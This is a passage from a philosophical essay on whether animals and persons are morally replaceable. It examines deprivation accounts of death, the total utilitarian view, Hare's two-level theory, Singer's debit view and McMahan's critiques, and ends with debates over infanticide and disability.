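A baby has no projects and no idea of death, so if death harms only beings with categorical desires in Belshaw's sense, it does not harm a healthy baby. Bradley thinks this implication refutes the argument. A defender could accept it and say that the baby's death harms the parents, but would then have to say that a doctor who saves a baby's life does not benefit the baby.

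He might instead count the categorical desires that the baby would have had later. This distinguishes the baby from the cow, which would never have had any, but it gives up the original reason for requiring categorical desires, which was that death frustrates them. The baby has not yet formed those desires, so death does not frustrate them. It harms her by taking away a future in which she would have wanted things and got them. If losing such a future is enough to harm a baby, the cow's loss of a future of wanting grass and getting it should count for something as well.

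Another difficulty for the deprivation formula is that it implies a newborn loses more by dying than a woman of thirty, because the newborn has more years ahead of her. Most people think the woman loses more. Jeff McMahan responds by discounting a future loss when the victim's psychological links to that future are weak. Both sides can still agree that death is bad for the baby, since they are disputing only how bad it is.

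### From the victim's loss to a verdict on killing

The deprivation account has uncomfortable results if we add up losses across individuals. Killing nine cows like the one in the example takes away 450 units, which is more than the woman loses. Carruthers imagines a burning kennel with its owner, an old and friendless man, unconscious on the floor. A rescuer has time to drag him out or open the dogs' cages, but not both. If all that matters is how much future enjoyment we save, we should rescue the dogs. Carruthers finds this outrageous and counts it as a reason to reject utilitarianism.

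We can resist the result without going that far. The figures of 5 and 10 units a year are only stipulations, and Bradley admits he cannot tell whether his dog has a better life than he does. Killing a person may also be wrong for reasons beyond the harm to her. On Carruthers's own view, it is wrong mainly because it violates her autonomy, and this would be so even if death did not harm her.

Bradley claims only that turning happy cows into hamburgers is bad for the cows. He does not infer that eating hamburgers is wrong, and his argument leaves open whether cows have the kind of moral status that would make their losses matter morally.

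A defender of replaceability can agree with that. The formula compares two lives that one cow might have had. Her successor appears in neither, so the formula can't be used to determine whether the successor's 50 units make up for the 50 that the first cow lost. Compensation normally goes to whoever suffered the loss. If the crooked lawyer gave the stolen millions to another young man, who enjoyed them just as much as the heir would have, the heir would still be millions short. But total enjoyment would be the same as if the heir had got the money, so a utilitarian who cares only about the total would have no reason to prefer that outcome.

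## The utilitarian case for killing and replacing

A utilitarian who holds the total view can agree with the deprivation account that death harms the cow by depriving her of 50 units of well-being. But he cares about those units because they are well-being, so he counts the 50 units her successor will have as a gain of the same kind. Unlike Bentham's defence of meat, this argument is compatible with the claim that animals are worse off for dying.

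In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, Jeff McMahan (2025) quotes the argument for giving the gain as much weight as the loss from Singer's *Practical Ethics*: if killing beings with pleasant lives is bad because of the loss of pleasure, then increasing the number of beings with pleasant lives would seem to be good. For a hedonist, killing the cow is bad because the world will contain less pleasure, and breeding another cow fully meets that objection. Anyone who still dislikes the exchange must think something else was wrong with the killing, but a hedonistic utilitarian can't find anything else unless the killing affects someone besides the cow.

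Allegri (2025), in *Peter Singer's Animal Ethics*, illustrates the total view with ten individuals who have 10 units of happiness each, or 100 in all. We could raise the total to 150 by giving each of them 5 more units, or by adding five newcomers with 10 each. On the total view, both changes are equally good. The same arithmetic applies to replacement. Removing one individual lowers the total to 90, and adding a newcomer with 10 units brings it back to 100.

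If the newcomer would be happier than the individual she replaces, the total view not only permits the exchange but requires it. A new cow with ten years ahead of her at 6 units a year would have 60 units in total, 10 more than the present cow would have if the farmer spared her. Hare accepted this consequence. Delon points out that Hare's position is stronger than Singer's in *Practical Ethics*, because it makes replacing animals a duty whenever that does the most good.

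Hare also argued from the animals' own interests. He held that we wrong animals only if we harm them overall, so we should judge the whole process of raising and killing them. He thought this process benefits animals that are happy while they live, since a short happy life is better than none. He said he would rather be a trout on a small fish farm in the English countryside than be almost any fish in the wild or never exist. But a trout that is glad to exist has a reason to want to go on existing, as Delon observes, and by the day of slaughter never existing is no longer an option. The total view avoids this difficulty because it requires only that the next trout's life depend on this one's death, not that this trout benefit overall.

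### The same sum for people

The calculation does not depend on species or intelligence, so it applies to the woman in the example as well as the cow. Eight new cows with 50 units each could even replace her, since together they would make up the 400 units she loses.

Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek say much the same in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* (Zuolo, 2016) quotes a passage in which they write that self-awareness has no significance of its own for a hedonist. Self-aware beings may be capable of greater pleasure, but presumably also of greater misery. Replacing a human life therefore takes more happiness than replacing a cow's if the human life contains more happiness, and less if it contains less.

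Singer had earlier tested the argument on humans whose minds are no more complex than an animal's. He imagines parents who can order a clone of each newborn child as a source of spare organs. Genetic changes keep the clones' minds at the level of an infant's. They live happily and suspect nothing until they are killed humanely, and the sale of their organs pays for the next generation of clones. When Buddhists object, a modern Leslie Stephen replies that if all the world were Buddhist, there would be no clones at all. Someone who defends eating bacon this way, but doesn't think being human matters in itself, will struggle to say why the clones are different.

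Singer also points out that the total view supports eating meat less than meat-eaters might hope. If creating happy life is good, we should presumably fill the planet with as much of it as we can. Small animals take up little room, so the argument seems to favour eliminating nearly all humans to make room for happy mice. If meat-eaters find a reason to prefer happy people to happy mice, that reason would also count against raising livestock, because the earth can support more people on plants than on meat, except on land suitable only for pasture.

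McMahan attributes these results to treating well-being as an impersonal good, to be increased no matter who has it, rather than to hedonism. A hedonist who holds the prior existence view sees no reason to create someone for the pleasure they would feel, so he would not think that creating a new cow makes up for killing another. On McMahan's diagnosis, a utilitarian who replaced pleasure with some other account of well-being but kept the total view would still have to accept that people are replaceable.

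Singer now holds the hedonistic form of utilitarianism. He confirms the change in his *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)* (2025) and credits it to his discussions with de Lazari-Radek. His current view on replacing people is less clear. Delon lists the 2014 book among the works that accept replaceability for persons as well as animals, while McMahan finds its discussion brief and inconclusive.

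### From miserable lives to happy ones

The total view implies that creating a happy being is good, and many people doubt that it is. Couples who decide not to have children don't seem to be withholding a benefit from anyone. Singer responds with the case of a couple who know that, because of a genetic defect, any child they conceive now will suffer terribly for a year or two and then die. Nearly everyone thinks the couple would do something bad by conceiving. The obvious explanation is the pain the child would feel, even though the child will never exist if they refrain. But if future pain is a reason against creating a child, it is hard to see why future happiness is not a reason in favour.

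The example also causes trouble for the prior existence view, which seems unable to count the child's misery as a reason against conceiving it.

Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, makes the same point by comparing lives with never existing. We can easily imagine a life that is worse than never existing, and once we admit that, we can't easily deny that some lives are better than never existing. Salt would have refused to make either comparison. Heikkinen notes that many philosophers now avoid Salt's objection by saying that a life can be good or bad for the one who lives it without being better or worse than anything else.

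One objection is that if the couple conceive the miserable child, someone suffers because of their choice, whereas nobody misses out if they decline to conceive a happy child. This explains why the couple have no duty to produce happy children. But Singer can accept that, because he claims only that creating a happy child is good, and many good acts are not duties.

A more serious weakness is that the argument does not establish how much good there is in creating a happy being. Someone could agree that the successor's ten happy years count for something and still think they count for much less than ten happy years taken from a cow who already exists. Replacement makes up for the loss only if the two count equally, or if the successor's life is good enough to make up the difference. Singer needs a further argument for that, and he looks for it in Parfit.

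### The Non-Identity Problem

Parfit's two women illustrate what he called the Non-Identity Problem. One doesn't take a pill that would cure her fetus, and the other doesn't wait to conceive a healthier child. The problem gets its name from the second case, where the woman's choice determines which child exists, so the child she has is not identical to the healthy one she could have had. Parfit and Singer both judge that the women act equally wrongly. If they are right, creating a better-off child in place of a worse-off one can be just as important as improving the life of a child who is already on the way. This seems to be the equality that replacement requires, because if a good that comes from creating someone can weigh as much as a good done to someone who exists, a new cow's ten years could weigh as much as the old cow's.

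McMahan answers that the women's choices are the wrong kind to compare with replacement. Each woman will have one child whatever she does. Parfit called these Same Number Choices, because the same number of individuals exist in every outcome, and he warned that we may have to think differently about Different Number Choices, where one outcome contains more individuals than another. Replacement is a Different Number Choice. If the farmer replaces his cow, two cows live in the stall during the ten years instead of one, even though it holds only one at a time either way.

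McMahan uses human lifespans to show how much the difference matters. On Parfit's view, our reason to create a person who will live to 80, rather than a different person who will live to 60, is as strong as our reason to save a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. Both acts add twenty years of life without changing the number of people. Some readers will agree with Parfit. Now suppose we can either save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, or create a new person who will live to 60. Each option provides sixty years of good life, but hardly anyone believes that we have as much reason to create the new person as to save the 20-year-old. Parfit never claimed that we do, and he did not infer from the two women that we have any reason to create a happy person rather than nobody.

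A defender of the total view can still say that the reasons are equal, and that we favour the 20-year-old because we think of her parents and friends. But most of us would save her even if she had neither. So McMahan seems right that the case of the two women does not support replaceability, and his example counts against the total view, at least for people.

The example of the two women is less decisive for cattle. Suppose a farmer can either pay a vet to save a sick cow or spend the same money on breeding a new one, and either cow would have ten good years. Many people would find this choice much closer than the human one. McMahan thinks that we have some reason to create happy beings and that some animals are replaceable, but he bases this partly on how weak an animal's stake in its own future is, which the example doesn't address.

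### Fear, grief and distrust

The standard utilitarian reply to alarm about what the total view implies for people is that killing a person also affects others, and the simple sum omits these effects. The woman's family will grieve, and strangers who hear of the killing will fear that they might be next. If doctors killed and replaced patients whenever the simple sum allowed it, people would be afraid to see a doctor. If the grief and fear come to 100 units, killing the woman and creating a successor with 400 units leaves the world 100 units worse off, and is therefore wrong on the total view.

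De Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on this answer to explain why killing humans is usually worse than killing animals. It works reasonably well for most actual murders. But a successor with more than 500 units ahead of her would more than make up for the grief and fear. As Allegri notes, secretly killing someone nobody will miss causes no grief or anxiety, so this defence fails in the same case as the Epicurean appeal to fear.

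Even where the side effects are large, they seem to be the wrong reason to object to the killing. Singer once wrote a dialogue with his daughter about painlessly killing Max, the family dog, and getting a puppy instead. *Can Killing an Animal Be Compensated For*, a page by the animal advocacy group United Poultry Concerns, quotes his remark to her that the family's distress is "a side effect of the killing" and does not make it wrong in itself. The group complains that this turns Max into a side effect of his own death. In *The Wrongness of Killing*, Ebert (2016) similarly argues that consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results, gives the wrong kind of explanation of why killing is wrong, as well as too many reasons to kill. A hedonistic utilitarian does count what the victim loses, but once a successor has cancelled that loss, only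 the effects on other people are left to count against the killing.

### Rules for everyday use

Hare set out a more ambitious defence in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Under his two-level utilitarianism, the right act is still the one that produces the most good, but we should not usually try to work out which act that is, because we rarely know enough about the consequences and tend to bias our estimates in our own favour. We do better by absorbing fairly simple rules so thoroughly that we feel guilty for even thinking of breaking them. Hare called this everyday thinking the intuitive level. At the critical level, which he reserved for moments of calm, novel cases and conflicts between rules, we reason as utilitarians and ask which rules would do the most good if people lived by them.

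Hare illustrated the two levels of moral thinking with a pair of imaginary characters. The archangel has unlimited information and no weaknesses, so he can work out the consequences of each act. The prole is so limited that he should always follow the rules. Real people are somewhere in between.

A rule against killing people would obviously be among the best rules to absorb. Berkey (2012), in a review of *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition*, a book by the American philosopher Gary Varner, explains how Varner applies Hare's theory to a familiar example. A doctor could save five dying patients by killing one healthy person and distributing his organs. If we stipulate that everything will go as planned, Varner accepts that the doctor should do it. But no real doctor could be sure enough of the consequences, so in practice he should follow the rule against killing patients. The same reasoning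 applies to a man who believes he could secretly replace the woman with someone happier. He cannot know that the secret will hold or that the successor will be happy, and he is probably fooling himself about his motives.

Zuolo doubts that the rule against killing is so secure. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend what they call esoteric morality, the idea that an act can be right if it stays secret, even though recommending it openly would be wrong. Zuolo argues that they have not shown why secret exceptions to the rule would be rare. Hare's appeal to our ignorance and bias is a decent reply as long as the killer is human. But it protects the woman only because people are bad at calculating, so it would not stop an archangel, who calculates perfectly, from replacing her whenever that increased total utility.

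### Respecting an animal and replacing it

Varner uses the two levels to design different rules for three groups of animals. Persons, in his unusually narrow sense, can tell the story of their own lives, and on present evidence only humans qualify. Near-persons, who include great apes, elephants, dolphins and crows, have a conscious sense of their own past and future. Merely sentient animals, who include most farm animals, can suffer or enjoy themselves but lack the abilities of the other two groups. He thinks every society should adopt the rule "Don't kill sentient animals unnecessarily" and teach respect for such animals, which means giving their interests direct consideration.

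*Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism* (Delon, 2020) explains how this leaves room for slaughter. Varner's rule doesn't cover practices that do more good than harm overall, and Varner and Hare both believe that raising happy animals for food can be such a practice. Factory farming does not meet this standard. Hare therefore called himself a demi-vegetarian, someone who "eats little meat, and is careful what kinds of meat" (quoted in the blog post *Demi-Vegetarianism*, 2005). He and his wife ate little or no meat at home and sometimes ate it in restaurants when there was no obvious alternative. Varner is attracted by a proposal to support the emptying rural counties of the American Great Plains with wind farms and vast unfenced herds of bison. Ranchers would kill the bison on the spot, with as little pain and disturbance as possible.

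The rancher in this scheme has to respect each bison and care about it for its own sake at the intuitive level, while regarding it as replaceable at the critical level. Bernard Williams thought that Hare's theory required an impossible combination of this kind. He argued that a moral disposition is a way of seeing a situation. If you have absorbed a rule, you see the person or animal in front of you as valuable in itself, and you can't keep seeing it that way while regarding your attitude as a device for maximising welfare.

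Hare anticipated this objection in *Moral Thinking*, where he wrote that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the overall aim of victory and the principles of his trade all at once. Dale Miller, who also defends the two-level view, says we needn't hold the two perspectives at the same time. Our ordinary moral feelings can survive an hour of cold reflection, and they return soon afterwards whether we want them to or not.

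Delon is willing to believe that about our feelings towards people, but he doubts that respect for farm animals is as resilient, because anyone who eats them has a motive to respect them less. He cites an experiment by Steve Loughnan and colleagues (2010), in which participants given dried beef credited cows with less of a mind and a lower moral status than participants given dried nuts did. In a 2011 study by Boyka Bratanova and colleagues, people thought tree kangaroos in Papua New Guinea less capable of suffering when they categorised them as food. Hank Rothgerber found in 2015 that people who eat only humanely produced meat broke their own rules more often than vegetarians did, and felt less guilty about it.

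These studies tested the effects of eating animals or thinking of them as food, so they don't show that believing animals are replaceable erodes respect for them. But the two-level case for humane farming depends on how real people would behave under its rules, and the studies give some reason to expect that they would behave worse than Hare and Varner hoped. In a 2017 essay, Varner also conceded something close to Delon's point about pets: loving an animal requires not thinking of it as replaceable, so owners should avoid thinking of their pets that way. Delon asks why people could still respect a steer they think of as replaceable if they couldn't love a dog they think of that way. He allows that a conscientious rancher might manage it, but shoppers buy the meat by the pound without ever meeting the steer.

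Singer uses similar reasoning to support a stricter rule than Varner's. He thinks a simple principle against killing animals for food may be the best way to teach people to consider animals' interests, even if some of those killings would do no harm overall. Delon also favours rules that lead away from animal farming. This is a utilitarian argument about which rules to teach, so it doesn't change the total view's calculation. If a farmer could kill and replace his cow without coming to care less about the next one, or encouraging anyone else to care less, doing so would still not be wrong on the total view.

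## Singer's case that persons cannot be replaced

For most of his career, Singer thought it could be permissible for a farmer to replace his cow, but not for anyone to replace the woman. He was then a preference utilitarian, judging acts by how far they satisfied or thwarted the preferences of everyone they affected. Killing a woman who wants to go on living thwarts what is probably her strongest preference, so it is wrong unless other preferences outweigh hers. This objection does not apply to killing a being that has no preference for continued life.

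Singer argues that only a self-conscious being can want to go on living, because wanting this requires seeing oneself as existing over time. In this debate, such a being is called a person. A merely conscious being feels pleasure and pain but does not see itself this way. When it falls asleep it expects nothing, and when it wakes it has no awareness of having existed before. Singer says that for such beings "birth and death cancel each other out". If a farmer killed a flock of such animals in their sleep and raised the same number in their place, the change would be no different, from the animals' point of view, from falling asleep and waking up.

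Singer tests this by imagining himself as a person and as a merely conscious being. As a person, he might want to finish his studies or have children. Those wishes concern a future beyond his next sleep, so he would lose more by dying than by being unconscious for a while. As a merely conscious being, he would have no such wishes to lose.

The philosopher Lori Gruen objected that a being can need a future without thinking about it. A cow walking towards greener grass must live a few more minutes to get it, and a baby who wants a cuddle must stay alive to get one. Gruen thinks both therefore have an interest in living, even if neither has any concept of life or death. Singer partly concedes the point in the National Humanities Center's *Comments on: Taking Life: Animals* (2011), a page of replies to his chapter. He accepts that the ability to anticipate the future comes in degrees, and says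 that painlessly killing an animal like Gruen's cow is wrong, but less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its future.

This makes the line between replaceable and irreplaceable beings less sharp than Singer's argument suggests. If the cow's wish for the grass counts at all, an equally happy successor doesn't quite make up for thwarting it, and the farmer needs a slightly happier one. (How far ahead actual cows look is a separate matter.)

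David Sztybel, another critic, pointed out that vets anaesthetise animals that have no idea an operation is coming. Avoiding the pain is in an animal's interest whether or not the animal takes an interest in it, and Sztybel thinks the same is true of future happiness. Singer replied that he wasn't sure a being without future-directed preferences has an interest in continued life, unless a merely possible being also has an interest in coming into existence. But the deprivation account distinguishes the two cases, because a cow the farmer kills gets 50 units less than she would have had, while his decision not to breed another deprives no cow of anything.

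### Two kinds of value

If only preferences counted, it would not be wrong to kill a merely conscious animal without replacing it. McMahan calls this highly implausible, and Singer also wanted to avoid it. In the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer tentatively suggested applying the total view to merely conscious beings and the prior existence view to self-conscious ones. Ingmar Persson recounts in *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995) that Singer dropped this idea in the second edition because he had come to think that preference utilitarianism alone could distinguish the two groups. By the third edition, in 2011, Singer had decided that preference utilitarianism was not enough, and he added another kind of value.

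Preference-dependent value comes from satisfying someone's preferences. Preference-independent value belongs to desirable states of consciousness, such as pleasure, regardless of anyone's preferences. Singer leaves open whether love, friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty also have preference-independent value.

He argues for this kind of value by comparing imaginary universes. The Nonsentient Universe never contains any sentient beings. The Peopled Universe contains several billion self-aware beings who enjoy love, meaningful work and art as good as Shakespeare's and Mozart's, but who are mortal and cannot satisfy all their desires. Singer thinks the Peopled Universe is obviously better. The Nonsentient Universe contains no unsatisfied preferences, so something other than satisfied preferences must make the Peopled Universe better. He also prefers a Happy Sheep Universe, where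 contented sheep graze, reproduce and die swiftly, to the Nonsentient Universe.

Singer admits that he has no argument to persuade someone who disagrees, and that a preference utilitarian could attribute our reaction to an evolved instinct to have children. Jan Narveson, who sees morality as a kind of agreement between people, disagrees with him. He thinks someone who would rather have an empty universe just has weird preferences and is entitled to them. Singer answers that people may be entitled to an opinion and still be mistaken.

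Because Singer accepts both kinds of value, he can treat the cow and the woman differently. If the cow is merely conscious, killing her loses 50 units of preference-independent value. It does not matter whose life contains this value, so a successor with 50 units restores it. Killing the woman loses 400 units of the same kind of value and also thwarts her desire to go on living. A successor can restore the 400 units, but Singer still has to explain why the successor's own desires cannot make up for the thwarted one.

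### Hart's objection and the debit view

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw this problem when he reviewed the first edition. He argued that preference utilitarians still aim to maximise the satisfaction of preferences. They allow other people's preferences to outweigh even desires to go on living, so he asked of those desires, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?" Suppose the woman's killer creates another woman who wants to live just as strongly and will get forty years of what she wants. According to the teaching notes *Killing vs Causing Pain and Replacing Simple Creatures*, Dale Jamieson makes the same objection, that the killer frustrates one desire to live but creates another, so there is no net loss.

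Singer answers that satisfying a desire somebody already has is different from creating a desire in order to satisfy it. We have a reason to bring water to a thirsty man, but no reason to make him thirsty just because water is plentiful. People sometimes create desires on purpose, for instance by walking to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but they do it because they already want the extra pleasure.

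He calls this the debit view of preferences. Creating a desire enters a debit in a kind of moral ledger, and satisfying the desire only cancels the debit, without producing a surplus of good. The new woman's desire to live is another debit. Her forty years of life will cancel it but leave no surplus to offset the desire that the killer thwarted.

The debit view also seems to explain why it is wrong to conceive a child who will be miserable, although we have no duty to conceive a happy one. The miserable child will have desires that cannot be satisfied, and these count as debits, while satisfying a happy child's desires only cancels the debits they created. But Singer loses part of this explanation once he adds preference-independent value, because the happy child's pleasure then makes it good to create her.

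Persson also noticed a tension between Singer's ledger of preferences and his claim that whether a desire is worth creating depends on whether the whole experience will be desirable. That claim sounds more like hedonism.

The debit view's worst consequence is that it would have been better if none of us had been born, because nobody satisfies every desire and so even the best life leaves a small debt. In the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993), Singer conceded that the ledger model as it stood "will not do". His 1987 essay *Life's Uncertain Voyage* had already offered another model, which compares life to a voyage. Preventing a voyage from starting does little harm, because the traveller has made no plans, but ending it halfway wastes a great deal of hope and effort. Near the end, less is at stake again. Zuolo quotes Singer's observation that we already think somewhat like this, since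 we don't make equal efforts to keep seriously ill people alive at every age. The voyage model explains why killing the woman at thirty-five is so bad, but it also suggests that killing someone at eighty-five is less bad.

In the third edition, Singer revisited the ledger and avoided its bleak conclusion by appealing to value that does not depend on preferences. On this view, the happiness in a good life can make up for the few desires that go unsatisfied.

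Leslie Francis, who works on law and ethics, asked why a utilitarian could not then outweigh any debit with larger credits. Singer agreed that a utilitarian could. In the National Humanities Center exchange, he said he meant only that a new life as good as the old one does not balance the debit of thwarting a desire to live. He added that this does not rule out killing one being for the sake of a successor with a much better life.

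That is a large concession. Singer thinks he has still defeated the replaceability argument, which requires only that the successor be as well off as the victim. But the woman in the example would probably want more protection than a rule that allows someone to kill her if they create a much happier person.

A person is also at risk from the preferences of people who already exist. R. G. Frey imagines millions of people who intensely desire one man's death, and asks why their combined desires should not outweigh his. Zuolo similarly argues that Singer cannot exclude cases in which one person's stronger preferences can be satisfied only by killing another. Singer answers Frey that all desires count at the most fundamental level, even a sadist's. But because torture hurts victims far more than abstaining frustrates sadists, he argues that we should build laws and habits that give sadistic desires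 no weight in everyday decisions. This defence by rules, like Hare's, works only if the overall balance of preferences favours those rules.

### Can satisfying a desire be good in itself?

McMahan thinks the debit view fits some desires, such as thirst. Drinking often does no more than end the thirst, though he notes that it can be intensely pleasurable if you are dehydrated enough. But he rejects the view for categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive.

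McMahan argues that we begin life with no desires and develop categorical ones only as our minds mature. If each new desire created a debt, forming an ambition and achieving it would leave us no better off than before. On a theory that well-being consists only in satisfied preferences, lives could then be bad or neutral but never good, and someone who never wanted anything would be as well off as anyone could be. A preference utilitarian can hardly accept that, since his theory starts from the claim that satisfying preferences is good. He therefore has to say that forming a desire and satisfying it is a positive good. McMahan sees no reason why this should be true for someone who already exists but not for someone newly created, so Hart's objection still applies.

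Singer could reply that new desires benefit us only when they serve older and broader ones, such as the desire to go on having a good life. McMahan answers that, on the debit view, a good life can consist only in satisfying the desires we already have, so there would be no point in wanting new ones that might end in frustration. But we plainly need new desires, because someone who finished her book, saw her children grow up and formed no further aims would have less and less to live for. Much of the good also lies in the effort to satisfy our desires. McMahan quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that being without some of the things you want is "an indispensable part of happiness".

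Singer could say that finishing a book is good because of the pleasure, which has value independent of preferences. This would allow good lives to have positive value despite his ledger model of preferences. But then everything that makes a life positively good would be independent of preferences, and preferences could only ever count against that life.

### The dilemma about priority

Because Singer recognizes two kinds of value, he has to say how to weigh them against each other, which he admits isn't easy. McMahan argues that neither possible answer supports the view Singer wants to defend.

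If enough preference-independent value can outweigh a thwarted desire, then persons are replaceable, though not one for one. Suppose the woman's desire to live has a weight of 1,000 units, on top of the 400 units of happiness she will miss. If her killer creates one successor with 400 units of happiness, the world ends up 1,000 units worse off. If he creates four, they add 1,600 units against a loss of 1,400, ignoring any of their own desires that go unsatisfied. Giving the woman's desire more weight only increases the number of successors he needs to create.

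Suppose instead that thwarted desires have lexical priority, meaning that no amount of preference-independent value can outweigh them. Then no number of happy successors could justify killing the woman. But every child will have some unsatisfied desires, and no amount of happiness in the child's life could make up for them. Having children would therefore always be wrong, a position known as antinatalism, which Singer had introduced preference-independent value to avoid.

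If Singer gave absolute priority only to the desire to go on living, a child's disappointments wouldn't count against having her, but her eventual death nearly always would, because most people die still wanting to live. To avoid this, Singer would have to treat a desire thwarted by a killer as worse than the same desire thwarted by heart disease. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, has no obvious basis for doing that.

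Giving preferences any priority also weakens the support that Singer drew from Parfit. McMahan points out that, on Parfit's view, benefiting an existing person matters no more than creating a better-off person instead of a worse-off one, if the benefits are equal. But Singer has to say that the existing person's benefit matters more if that person wants it.

McMahan offers a better version of Singer's theory. Singer could drop the debit view and count satisfied preferences as a positive good, but only for those who exist or will exist whatever we choose. He could keep impersonal reasons to create happiness and avoid misery, while giving preferences strong but not absolute priority. Having children would then be permissible, creating a miserable child would be wrong, and killing a person to replace her would almost never be justified. But enough happy newcomers would still justify it, and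 McMahan notes that the newcomers could be animals. He therefore thinks a purely utilitarian theory cannot fully protect persons, and his own account of killing goes beyond utilitarianism.

### Singer becomes a hedonist

Singer has not defended the combination against these objections. In his 2025 foreword to the special issue of *Ethics & Bioethics* that contains McMahan's article, he says that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties" the combination gets him into. His excuse is that he began to doubt preference utilitarianism around the time his publisher expected the third edition.

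Singer turned to hedonism more because of his views on the foundations of ethics than because of replacement. He had followed Hare in treating moral judgements as prescriptions that we must be willing to apply to everyone, no matter whose place we are in, and had derived preference utilitarianism from that. But by the time he and de Lazari-Radek published *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he had come to believe in objective moral truths. They defended hedonism again in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), a reply to Parfit and other critics.

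For a hedonist, a desire to go on living matters only through its effects on pleasure and pain. When Singer became a hedonist, he therefore gave up the one feature that made persons irreplaceable on his earlier view. In the 2014 book, he and de Lazari-Radek give the problem only about three pages and rely on the grief and fear that killing people causes. Zuolo thinks that by moving to hedonism, Singer endorses replaceability even more clearly. McMahan thinks the move makes little difference, because preference utilitarianism had already failed to protect persons.

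Singer's later statements are brief. Allegri (2024), in *Singer and the New Animal Liberation*, cites Singer's remark in *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), made while explaining why we may crush a mosquito, that the capacity to feel pain does not confer a right to life. Allegri finds this hard to reconcile with *The Way We Eat* (2006), where Singer and Jim Mason argued that even animals with no sense of the future lose something by dying early, such as more food and more sex. He thinks Singer has moved between three positions: that death does not harm merely sentient beings, that it harms them less than it harms persons, and that it harms them but a new animal's life can compensate for the harm.

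The two passages don't strictly conflict, because an animal can lose something by dying without having a right to life. But neither settles whether a hedonist may replace a person, and the 2025 foreword doesn't settle it either. In it, Singer says that few philosophers do their best work at his age, and he invites younger ones who share his outlook to answer his critics.

### Infants, impaired humans and the organ bank

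Not every human is a person in Singer's sense. Herlinde Pauer-Studer's *Peter Singer on Euthanasia* quotes his early remark that killing "a snail or a day-old infant" thwarts no desires of the relevant kind. The same is true of a fetus, and of a human whose impairments have kept them from ever becoming self-conscious. According to Baptist News Global's *Princeton professor says killing disabled newborns is acceptable* (2006), Singer agrees with opponents of abortion that there is no sharp ethical distinction between a fetus and a newborn, but he draws the opposite conclusion.

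Killing Singer's cloned organ donors thwarts no desire to go on living, and the happiness of the next generation of clones replaces theirs.

A meat-eater who rejects the organ bank might object to the genetic modification, which deprived each embryo of a normal human mind, rather than to the killing. That would explain much of our horror without implying that killing pigs is wrong. But this objection concerns only what the breeders did before the clones were conscious, so it is no reason against killing the clones afterwards. A reader who is sure that killing them would be wrong can also take the case as evidence that lacking self-consciousness does not make a being replaceable.

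Singer's best-known example, from the second edition of *Practical Ethics*, is an infant with haemophilia, a disorder that prevents blood from clotting properly. His mother wanted two children and already has a healthy one. Caring for him may leave her unable to cope with a third child, but if he died she would have another, who would probably have a happier life. Singer says that on the total view it would be right to kill the boy if this had no bad effects on anyone else. On the prior existence view, his death is a loss that the next child's happiness does not offset.

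The boy is not in unbearable pain, and Singer says that a child with haemophilia probably has a life worth living, so the case is quite different from ending the life of an infant who can only suffer. *Infanticide in bioethics* (Baranová, 2025) describes the Groningen Protocol, a 2004 Dutch framework for doctors who end the lives of newborns in unbearable suffering. The protocol requires the consent of both parents and did not come from Singer's theory. A person could support it and still reject Singer's claims about haemophilia.

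Singer's reply to those who find the conclusion bizarre is that we already treat some disabled human fetuses as replaceable. When a prenatal test reveals a serious condition, many women have an abortion and try to conceive again. McMahan finds the comparison partly persuasive, since a premature baby can be less developed than a late-term fetus, and it is hard to see why birth alone should make the baby irreplaceable.

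Critics dispute the comparison. Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva had defended what they called "after-birth abortion" on similar grounds, and Baranová reports Regina Rini's reply that one of their arguments could equally well support banning abortion. Lindsay Porter adds that a justification for ending a pregnancy may not apply to a newborn, whose situation is different. One difference that matters on Singer's own terms is that after birth, somebody else can look after the child. If another couple will adopt the boy with haemophilia, his mother can have her third child without his death, and Singer agrees that killing him would then be "a straightforward loss".

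In *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), Singer and Helga Kuhse set further limits. They say that killing a baby whose parents want it wrongs the parents, and they call for written parental consent and certification by two experienced doctors. Singer also worries about weakening trust in medicine. These limits would protect nearly all infants, but most of the limits depend on other people's wishes, fears or willingness to adopt. The baby's own claim is mainly not to suffer. An unwanted baby with no adopters, who most needs protection, would have little.

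Disability scholars have attacked the comparison of lives on which the haemophilia case depends. Eva Feder Kittay and Adrienne Asch, whose work Baranová summarises, argue that such comparisons reflect prejudice, and that discrimination and lack of support often make disabled people's lives harder than their impairments do. Doctors' forecasts are also unreliable. Baranová gives the example of a baby born at 23 weeks whose brain scan suggests extensive injury. Some babies with similar scans survive with minimal impairment, while others develop severe cerebral palsy.

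Katie Booth put some of these concerns to Singer, as she describes in *What I Learned About Disability and Infanticide from Peter Singer*. He found surveys of disabled people compelling but did not think they could represent people too severely disabled to answer one. He also declined to list which disabilities would qualify, saying it wasn't his place to tell parents what to do. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, quotes a later interview in which he still thought parents should have the option in some cases of severe disability. That remark does not show that he still relies on replacement, since one can defend ending some of these lives by appealing to suffering alone.

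Better information about disabled lives would change many of Singer's verdicts, but not the principle behind them. If the next child were certain to be happier, the total view would still favour replacing the infant. To rule this out, opponents need to find something in the infant that makes it irreplaceable.

Some Kantians and natural law theorists say that the infant's humanity protects it. Baranová cites Christine Korsgaard's view that infants have dignity as members of a rational kind, whatever they can do now, and Robert George's view that the newborn is the same organism as the adult it will become. The case of the clones shows how this idea differs from an appeal to potential. The clones will never become rational, so potential gives them no protection, but membership of a rational kind still might. Singer would call that speciesism, meaning favouritism towards humans just because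 they are human. His opponents answer that his own test ranks humans by intelligence, and so threatens people with dementia or severe intellectual impairments.

*Infanticide and Infant Bodily Rights*, a recent paper introduced by its author in a BMJ blog post, argues instead that even if infants have no right to life, they may have rights over their bodies that killing would violate. This would make the organ bank wrong without implying that abortion is wrong, but a defender would still have to say whether pigs have such rights too.

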